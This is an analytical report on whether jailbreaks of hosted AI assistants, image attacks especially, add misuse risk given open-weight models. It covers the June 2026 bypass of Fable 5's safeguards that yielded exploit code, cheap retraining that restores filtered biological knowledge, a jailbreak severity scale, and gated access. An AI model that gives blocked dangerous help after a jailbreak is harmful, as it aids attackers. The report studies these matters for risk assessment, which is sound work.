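An open model without safeguards always answers, so under the marginal-risk formula, an image attack on a hosted assistant adds risk only if its success rate is higher than the usefulness of the open model's answers as a percentage of the assistant's. If the open model's answers are 90% as useful, the attack must succeed more than 90% of the time. In the tests by Azulay and colleagues, the best image attack succeeded less than half the time on three of the four hosted models, so attacks on those three would add no risk for someone with an open model nearly as useful as the assistant. But if the open model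 cannot do a task at all, any attack that sometimes works adds risk.

The stronger version therefore narrows the argument but doesn't refute it. A hosted assistant can add risk only where it is more capable or easier to use than the best open model available to a misuser.

### How far ahead hosted models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured proprietary models' lead over open models in days. He took each open model's score on an index that combines many tests, then found the day when a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

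The lag was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so the date of a measurement matters. Among earlier releases, the lag when the weights came out was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

The research group Epoch AI, which uses a different index, found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap on Epoch's index at 5 points on 1 September.

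These figures may understate the lead. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide because developers can train on public questions, sometimes by accident. The analysis may predate the Kimi K3 models.

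Safeguards can also lower a hosted model's score. Mozilla notes that one widely used index scores Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as deployed systems, including their fallbacks. If a classifier sends a test question to a weaker model, the score reflects the weaker model's answer. A successful jailbreak might give an attacker access to abilities that the score doesn't reflect.

The lead also varies with the task. Mozilla used METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete to estimate that open models are about 4.4 months behind. It also estimated that models of either kind can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. A single question about a photograph would fall well within that limit. On this evidence, choosing a hosted model over an open one helps a misuser less with a few questions than with a long project carried out by an AI agent.

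In cybersecurity, the lead has been larger than the overall figures suggest. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on tasks including building working attacks from known software flaws (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The leading open model there was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, so the estimate may predate Kimi K3.1 Pro.

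If hosted models lead open models by three or four months, any particular ability is exclusive to hosted models for only about that long. Suppose a hosted assistant learns to diagnose one kind of failed experiment from a photograph, and an open model can do the same 93 days later. Access to the hosted assistant could add risk through that ability for those 93 days. After that, it could add risk only for people who find the hosted assistant easier to use than the open model. But hosted models keep improving, so at any time they are likely to have some abilities that open models lack.

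### The lead in images and biology

The overall indexes combine many abilities into one number, so they don't measure how far ahead hosted models are at understanding images. That lead could be larger than the overall one, because fewer open developers compete in image understanding.

SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test could allow a direct comparison of open and closed models, because 172 of the 279 questions in its current version require images. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest flagship scored about 61% on both the current and original versions, excluding questions it refused to answer. Reflection's results for open models are not directly comparable, because it tested 13 models on only the 107 text questions in the current version. GLM-5.2 scored highest among them, at 56.4%.

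The difference of about five points only roughly measures the lead in virology. Reflection counted refusals as wrong, which could make the open models look worse. The picture questions may also be harder or easier than the text ones, although human experts scored about 21% on each set. If usefulness were proportional to test scores, GLM-5.2's answers would be about 92% as useful as GPT-6.2 Astra's, and an attack on the hosted model would need to succeed more than 92% of the time to add risk.

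A team could easily make the missing measurement by giving the 172 picture questions to Kimi K3.1 Pro and to a hosted model with its safeguards off, and scoring both the same way. If they scored about the same, the reply would apply to pictures as well as text, at least in virology. If the hosted model did much better, image input could give help that no open model yet matches.

### Reflection's case for releasing Beam

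Reflection, an American company, used the open-model reply in November 2026 to assess its first open-weight model, Beam. It concluded that Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability was "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline" and rated the risk as Limited under its own safety framework.

The main evidence was a comparison of Beam with 12 other open models. Four of the tests asked biology questions in text:

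| Test | Human reference | Kimi K3 | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 47.9% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology troubleshooting | 21.1% | 50.5% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Work with human pathogens | 31% | 60% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

Beam had the highest score on human pathogens, but four other models were within one percentage point. It ranked eleventh on two tests that required completing a long task on a computer. Beam also refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests, the second-highest rate among the models. These results support the claim that Beam provides little biological knowledge beyond what other open models provide.

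Reflection also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific or technical education. Each had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus, with ten using only Beam and ten using only Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, and the average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. However, nine people in the Beam group and eight in the Kimi K3 group scored zero, and one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

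Reflection acknowledges that the difference was not statistically significant, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial is too small to support that conclusion. If one person in a group of ten scores above zero, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The trial also had no group without AI, which is needed to measure uplift. It gives some reason to think Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3, but very little evidence of how much either helps.

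Reflection ran the biology tests with each model's recommended settings. Assessing the stronger version of the reply requires a harder test, because a misuser could retrain the model first. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, it trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with open and closed models. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3. A similar test of Beam would show whether retraining brings out abilities that the ordinary tests missed.

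Reflection's finding has little bearing on images. The company describes Beam as a model for coding, reasoning and work as an agent, and its summary doesn't mention image input. All the biology question sets it used were text only.

### Anthropic's claim about Fable 5

In August 2026, Anthropic came to nearly the opposite conclusion about its own model. It wrote that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else", and gave this as a reason for the model's strict biology safeguards. If that was right, the open-model reply failed for at least some of Fable 5's capabilities.

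Both companies could be right, because Reflection compared Beam with other open models, while Anthropic compared a leading hosted model with everything available elsewhere. A hosted model can be dangerously ahead of the alternatives even if a new open model adds nothing to the existing ones.

The claims also share a weakness, because each supports what its company had decided to do. Reflection was releasing a model, and Anthropic was explaining to frustrated users why it blocked so many questions. Anthropic's claim is harder for outsiders to judge because its announcement cited capability assessments without giving their results, while Reflection published detailed results.

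Anthropic's claim may also be out of date. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro is more capable overall than Fable 5 was, and anyone can download it. Fable 5 may have had unusual strengths in biology, though, so an overall score doesn't settle which model is more capable there. Testing both models without safeguards on the same biology tasks would help to settle that.

Even if Fable 5 still has capabilities that no other model offers, image input adds risk only if it makes those capabilities easier to reach or more useful.

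### Removing the knowledge before release

If developers could release open models without the dangerous knowledge, the reply would be weaker, because misusers would no longer have a good alternative to hosted models. Developers could try this by filtering the data before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Bengio and colleagues cited evidence that filtering resists tampering much better than defences added later. Newer work estimates that the cost of that resistance is low.

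Maiwald and colleagues, most of them at AISI, studied protein language models, which process protein sequences instead of text and learn by predicting the missing parts. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on the full data and some on data without viral proteins.

Filtering worked, and it worked better on larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, though, and filtering made almost no difference for some others.

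The team then trained the filtered models on the proteins it had removed. This restored almost all of the lost performance, and the most expensive case cost between $47 and $79 in computing. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also found that retraining could restore excluded knowledge quickly in some cases.

Restoring the 3-billion-parameter model took at least 350 times as much computing as restoring the 35-million-parameter one. If the cost rose in proportion to size from there, restoring a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would cost about $74,000. This extrapolation is very uncertain because it goes from a small protein model to a language model almost a thousand times as large. It suggests that filtering might stop a casual misuser, but not an organisation with money.

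Results on language models look similar once converted into dollars. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens. In a University of Oxford news article, one of the researchers said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing this safeguard on a model with 6.9 billion parameters would cost less than $100. That estimate assumes the person already has suitable training data and the skill to use it, which are probably harder to get than the money.

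AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify releasing weights. Filtering makes a released model less useful to someone who doesn't modify it. For a model that reads images, developers would presumably have to filter pictures and captions too, because the model can learn from a diagram what they removed from the text.

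Moonshot tried a related approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the company reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities amid growing fears of AI-powered attacks. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

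The cut therefore made K3.1 Pro weaker than it would have been, but the model's release still greatly increased what people can do with open models. Kimi K3's 33% is close to the 32.2% in the July test by AISI and CAISI, so the two tests may be the same. If they are, K3.1 Pro scored higher after the cut than the top US models had averaged in July. Moonshot AI built K3.1 Pro on the same base as Kimi K3 and mainly changed the later training. Cutting data at that stage would not remove what the base model had already learned.

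### A baseline that rises with every release

A critic can object that this reply lets each developer point to the previous developer's model, so the small increases in risk that Bengio and colleagues warned about add up. In 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing models before releasing it. Reflection later included the larger gpt-oss model among the 12 open models it compared with Beam, and the next developer can now compare a new model with Beam.

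The choice of baseline matters a lot for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its hacking score is 9.5 percentage points lower than that of the version Moonshot would have released without the cut, but 48 points higher than Kimi K3's.

The reply survives this objection if the question is only what one new assistant adds today. A misuser in December 2026 can download Kimi K3.1 Pro even if a company removes image input from its hosted assistant. But comparing a new assistant with the open models already available does not show whether the total risk is acceptable. To judge that, developers would also need a fixed baseline, such as the open models of January 2026 or what novices can do with the internet alone. The Active Site trial had an internet-only group, so researchers could repeat it with newer models and see whether the difference between the groups grows.

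### People who cannot run a large model

Another objection is that an open model is no alternative for someone who cannot run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill the memory of about 20 H200s, which are data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes each. At the $5 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume for one H200, renting them would cost about $100 an hour. A small organisation could afford that for a while, but would also need someone who can set up the system.

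Other open models need much less. In a compressed format that Reflection supports, Beam would take up about 280 gigabytes and fit on three of these chips, which together cost about $15 an hour. Muse Glimmer, which also reads images, can run on a user's own device. All 13 models in Reflection's comparison, including Muse Glimmer, scored at least 48.3% on the human-pathogen test, well above the human reference of 31%. Someone with a good computer can therefore run a fairly knowledgeable model that accepts pictures, though it is probably much weaker than a leading hosted model at long or difficult tasks.

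Most people also don't have to run open models themselves, because companies host them. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that Moonshot could spread Kimi K3 far beyond its own computers by giving away the weights. Using a hosted copy can be as simple as using any other assistant, and sometimes simpler when the subject is biology.

In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes sending a legitimate question about a laboratory method to two Claude models and four leading open ones through an online service. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the other five models answered. The expert who had written the question graded the answers, giving Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro the highest score, 85%, and Claude Opus 5 75%. The comparison cost $4.59, including five cents for DeepSeek's answer. One question and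 one grader are too few to rank the models, and the question was harmless. But for this researcher, the open models were easier to use than Opus 5.5, so a hosted assistant isn't always more convenient.

The objection is strongest for people who would use the assistant already on their phone and never look for another. The added risk then depends on how many people would misuse an assistant on impulse but would not spend an hour finding an alternative. We can't learn that number from any of the measurements of the lead.

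### Records, bans and fixes

A hosting company's records, bans and repairs make an attack on its assistant less dangerous than the same attack on an open model. Some people may see this difference as a weakness in the reply, but it favors the hosted assistant. A careful misuser choosing between two equally capable models would have good reason to pick the one that leaves no record with its developer.

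SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, without its classifiers, on a set of hazardous biology tasks, and it refused only 2.1% of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout. If OpenAI had published the weights of the early version, people could have kept using it even after this repair.

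A company that hosts its own model can also withdraw it completely, as Anthropic temporarily did with Fable 5 in June 2026, but nobody can do this with copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Each company that hosts Kimi K3.1 Pro decides how carefully to screen its users, and anyone who finds one company too strict can try another.

These controls therefore strengthen the reply in the case of a careful misuser. They also show that if a hosted assistant adds little risk because of open models, then much of the risk comes from those models. Reflection's argument for Beam then has the awkward consequence of shifting responsibility to earlier releases.

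### Using several models together

Finally, a misuser can combine an open model with a hosted assistant, for example by having the assistant help alter the open model. Maiwald and colleagues point out that some people lack the skill to retrain a language model. But much of retraining is ordinary programming, which hosted assistants help with every day. The assistant could help with that part without revealing anything about viruses, so its classifiers may not block the request.

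Related work on specialised biological tools suggests that coding assistants are becoming good enough for this. Some developers publish a paper about such a tool but withhold part of what others would need to copy it. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduced a test of whether AI agents can recreate tools from limited information. SecureBio gave the test to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. The model scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, sometimes outperforming the published tool. The public cannot use that version, so a misuser would also have to get the ordinary assistant to do the work.

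The reply does not rule out this kind of risk, since the hosted assistant may be what helps someone remove an open model's safeguards. But the risk comes mainly from coding ability. Someone can paste code and error messages into a text-only assistant, so image input adds little to this combination. Image input could matter more if a misuser got a plan from an open text model and then sent a hosted assistant photographs of the work. An open model that reads images could take over that part too, though whether it would do as well depends on how far the hosted assistant leads in image understanding, which the picture questions could measure.

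## What happened when a government acted on a bypass of a public assistant?

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after researchers bypassed its safeguards and got it to use dual-use knowledge about software vulnerabilities. The government concluded that public access to the model was a threat, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for almost three weeks. Anthropic replied that other models, including one that anyone can download, could do the same things. The case involved typed prompts, so it is not evidence about images, but it is relevant to whether public access to an assistant adds misuse risk.

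### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, with strong safeguards for general use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times in advance and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

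Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon called administration officials about it on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials decided to cut off access, and President Trump approved it.

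On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., three days after its launch. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

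The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier, which Anthropic had trained to detect the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

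### What the government was worried about

The directive did not explain the national security concern in detail. Most of what is known about the government's reasoning comes from unnamed officials and a social media post by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI.

According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, so could foreign adversaries. This resembles the fourth premise of the argument about vision, that people who mean harm can use a public assistant too. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

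Kahn (2026) writes in *Fortune* that Mythos can find several vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help, and that it was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's test networks. Fable 5 uses the same model with safeguards, so officials may have feared that a small gap in those safeguards would lead to a larger one.

The news outlet Semafor cited unnamed sources who said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. It was unclear what evidence supported the suspicion. Even if it was correct, the group might have gained nothing it couldn't have got from another model.

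The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. Sacks wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there was a "lack of seriousness" at the company, and that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source at Anthropic said the government called at one o'clock on the Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and would not describe the threat. Kahn reports that it is unclear when Amazon first told Anthropic about its finding.

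### Anthropic's comparison with other models

Anthropic's main defence was a test of marginal risk, which checked whether less capable models could also identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all could. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, and it names eight, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

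If these results are right, the bypass added no risk on the tasks in the report. Someone who wanted those answers for misuse could have downloaded Kimi K2.7, which the directive did not cover, and run it without being monitored.

The results are weaker evidence about harder tasks. In its first statement, Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as minor, relatively simple and previously known. A test easy enough for every model to pass can't show how far ahead the best one is. Some of the models' training data might also have included descriptions of these flaws. Anthropic reported that the other models could find them, but not how often they succeeded or how much help they needed.

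A better test would have used the same technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 could complete. If Fable 5 still refused or failed, the government would have had much less reason to fear a larger gap. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any capabilities unique to Mythos, but it published no results from such a test.

Anthropic was also an interested party. It was losing access to customers, and it chose which models to compare and which results to publish. Its account became less favourable over time. In its statement of 12 June, it mentioned only the identification of minor vulnerabilities, but in its post of 30 June it mentioned the exploit code.

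Anthropic next published a list of the activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. Exploit development is in the "high-risk dual use" category, which the company expects to block until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. Anthropic called the bypass a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work, but by its own list, it appears that the safeguards should have stopped at least one output, the code described above. Even if the safeguards failed in that instance, the failure added no risk if Haiku 4.5 would have written the same code for anyone who asked.

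### Outside comment

Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a former government adviser on cybersecurity, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, Fable 5 had found and repaired flaws, ordinary work that defenders need from any AI model. Kahn notes that an attacker could use the same ability to find exploitable flaws.

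Moussouris also wrote that the vulnerability "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been half right. If Anthropic's figure is accurate, its new classifier stops nearly all uses of the technique, but it makes the model worse for defenders when it flags their routine work.

She was one of about 100 cybersecurity professionals who signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised the letter. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that they already used other models, including open ones, for the same work. They had an interest in keeping a tool they found useful, but they also had direct experience of the alternatives.

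Anthropic disagrees with its defenders on this point. It describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and says that safeguards keep Fable 5 from giving the public that advantage. A complete failure of those safeguards would have added little risk if the letter is right. But if Anthropic is right, the safeguards were blocking access to a capability that attackers could not get elsewhere, and the government had good reason to investigate any gap in them.

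Some critics objected mainly to the process. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that export restrictions on leading models might sometimes be justified, but only under clear rules and consistent standards. He questioned whether the administration's hostility towards Anthropic had influenced the decision. Kahn relays an unnamed source's claim that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat", may have contributed to the controls. If politics did play a part, the decision is weaker evidence about the technical risk.

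### Who was right?

The government lifted the controls after 18 days, but this doesn't settle the dispute. The new classifier may have satisfied officials, which would suggest that they still thought the problem was real. They may instead have decided on closer inspection that the finding was minor, or yielded to complaints from companies that wanted the model back.

Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the update and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This would be notable evidence in Anthropic's favour, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. But we have only Anthropic's account of it, and strong safeguards can still have a gap. FAR.AI's test for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* doesn't help much here, because it dates from late July, after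 the model's return.

The government could have been right to act on Friday even if the finding was minor, because officials had heard about it the night before and could not yet know how broadly the technique worked. A pause is justified if the chance of a serious gap, multiplied by the harm attackers could do before a fix, exceeds what users lose in the meantime. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access. These users included defenders who were using the model to repair software. Neither side published an estimate of the chance or the harm.

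Anthropic's objection to the government's standard is more persuasive than the company's tests. Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, which work only in specific circumstances, so recalling every model that has one would stop nearly all new releases. Such a rule would repeat the mistake of treating a successful attack as proof of added risk. The administration's standard appears to have been narrower, covering only models at the level of Mythos or above. Still, a picture that got one blocked answer out of such a model could lead to the model's withdrawal, even if a typed request to another assistant would have worked just as well.

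### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to describe how serious the bypass was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said it was drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Soon afterwards, it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

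The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, where misuse would have severe consequences.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
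- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, scores zero.

Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

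Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 that affected common logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Suppose a researcher finds that a certain kind of picture gets a hosted assistant to identify software flaws that it would refuse to look for in response to a typed request. The ratings might be:

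| Criterion | The invented picture attack | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The assistant finds slightly more flaws than the best open-weight model | Low |
| Breadth | The same kind of picture works for many types of flaw | High |
| Ease of weaponization | It usually works on the first try, but an expert must turn the flaws into an attack | Medium |
| Discoverability | It took the researcher months to find, and only the developer knows about it | Zero |

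If the researcher posted a working picture online, discoverability would rise from zero to the full score, even though the assistant had not changed. If a new open-weight model could find all the same flaws, the attack would drop to CJS-0, however widely people had shared the picture. Image input affects the rating only if it changes one of the four criteria, for example by letting the assistant do something that no text-only tool can.

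Like the formula for marginal risk, the scale starts from what an attacker could already do, but it adds scores where the formula multiplies. A jailbreak that adds very little capability could therefore get a fairly high total because it is broad, easy to use and public. This scoring may be sensible for a company deciding what to fix first, since a well-known technique can become more dangerous as the model improves, but it is less suitable for estimating how much risk the jailbreak adds today.

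The scale also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. Anthropic says Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, so it would probably rate CJS-0. The administration was apparently worried about what else the underlying model could do, which a score based on what a jailbreak has already produced may not reflect. Whoever does the scoring could account for this by raising the level, but only if they choose to.

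Developers may not be the best judges of jailbreak reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes from experience at FAR.AI that developers listen to these reports but dispute their severity, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale could make those disputes easier to follow, but people who disagree about what other models can do will still score capability gain differently.

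Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match Anthropic's draft, so the proposal is probably its successor. Ferreira compares the proposed system to CVSS, the standard scale that security teams use to rate software flaws.

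Anthropic's published draft covers only cybersecurity, so it includes no way to rate jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay researchers who report such jailbreaks. If a researcher found a picture that got an assistant to answer blocked questions about virology, the developer and the government would have no agreed measure of how serious it was, much as in June.

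## What does gated access change?

Gated access means any rule that limits who can use a model or one of its capabilities. These rules are usually selective, though in June 2026 Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 because it could not reliably tell which of them were foreign nationals. The main gates now in use block certain subjects for the public but open them to professionals the company has checked. They can keep a casual misuser away from the most advanced help with biology and hacking, but they do much less to stop someone who can switch to an open-weight model. Companies gate by subject and leave image upload open to everyone.

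### Passing a question to a weaker model

Suppose a student asks Claude Fable 5.1 a question about a virus. Safety classifiers check the request, and if one of them fires, Claude Opus 5 answers instead. Anthropic says it informs users whenever this happens. The classifiers don't check who is asking, so a professor of virology with a public account gets the same treatment as the student.

Anthropic prefers this fallback to a refusal because the user still gets an answer from a capable model, but a misuser gets one too. If Fable's answer is worth 1 to a misuser and Opus's is worth 0.7 (invented figures), the gate reduces the value of the answer by only 0.3. Anthropic has long used classifiers on its other models to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, so the most dangerous requests should fail on Opus too.

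When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, even when customers reach them through another company's platform. It says it does not train new models on these records, logs every time a person looks at them, and almost always deletes them after that period. The records can reveal an attack spread over many requests, which a classifier checking one exchange at a time might miss.

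### One model in two versions

A biologist at an approved organisation can avoid the fallback by using Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes it as the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards, available through two trusted access programmes. The Cyber Verification Program is for people who defend computer systems. The Life Sciences Verification Program is for professionals in biology and medicine, and it loosens only the safeguards that affect their research, so a vaccine researcher who passes the check still can't use the model to write software exploits.

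Anthropic developed the life sciences programme with the US government and kept it small at first. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* describes it as invite-only, and in September only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Organisations can now apply to use the latest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, though access is still limited to those that have been vetted.

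The two versions grew out of a staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users before many. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of security teams and companies that maintain critical software. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, after building safeguards it considered strong enough. OpenAI also released GPT‑4V in stages in 2023, but the public eventually got the same model as the early testers. Anthropic has released the Mythos models to the public only in the restricted Fable form.

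### OpenAI's models for biologists

OpenAI has built a separate family of models, GPT-Rosalind, for life sciences research. It developed one of them from GPT-5.5 but trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes trusted access as the model's primary safeguard, so most of the protection depends on choosing the right users.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains how an organisation gets access. Someone with authority to represent the organisation applies, verifies it, and describes the research and how the model will help. If OpenAI approves, an owner or administrator accepts the terms, and the organisation then enables access for individual users. Approval of one university laboratory doesn't extend to others at the same university. Users may not share their credentials or offer the model to outsiders through their own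 product.

OpenAI grants approval in two tiers, Discovery and Research. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. Research includes a newer model based on GPT-6 and requires a further review. An organisation that OpenAI trusts less can therefore still get useful help, but with closer monitoring.

The programme has grown quickly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*, eligible organisations worldwide have been able to use it since 11 September 2026. OpenAI also sponsors access for people working on pandemic defences. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names a company that screens DNA orders, a US national laboratory, and a coalition that funds vaccines.

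### Early access for the government

The US government has its own gate, which applies before a model's public release. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* mentions a White House executive order that set up a voluntary framework for companies to share leading models with the government before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the June 2026 order called for access up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare concluded that the framework works as a licensing system in practice.

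Under this framework, officials examine a model rather than its users, and they can delay its release. Outsiders can't judge how well this works. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by The Information in November 2026, reported that the administration would not release details, so the public doesn't know whether officials test for image attacks.

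Forrester connects the order to Anthropic's 30-day records and suggests that safety monitoring now sits close to "potential government visibility". The connection looks weak because the order concerns access to models before release, while Anthropic's records contain users' conversations after release. The shared 30-day period is not evidence that officials read those conversations.

| Gate | What the gatekeeper checks | What passing unlocks | What the gatekeeper records |
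|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Early partners | Use before the public | Varies (OpenAI studied samples of GPT‑4V testers' requests) |
| Fallback on Fable | Each request | Fable's own answer | 30 days of traffic, with exceptions for some businesses |
| Anthropic's verification programmes | Organisations and professionals | Looser safeguards in one field | 30 days of traffic by default, with similar exceptions |
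| GPT-Rosalind | An organisation, its research and its chosen users | Models that refuse less in biology | Use of the model, with stricter monitoring in the Discovery tier |
| Government early access | The model | Public release without objection | No published details |
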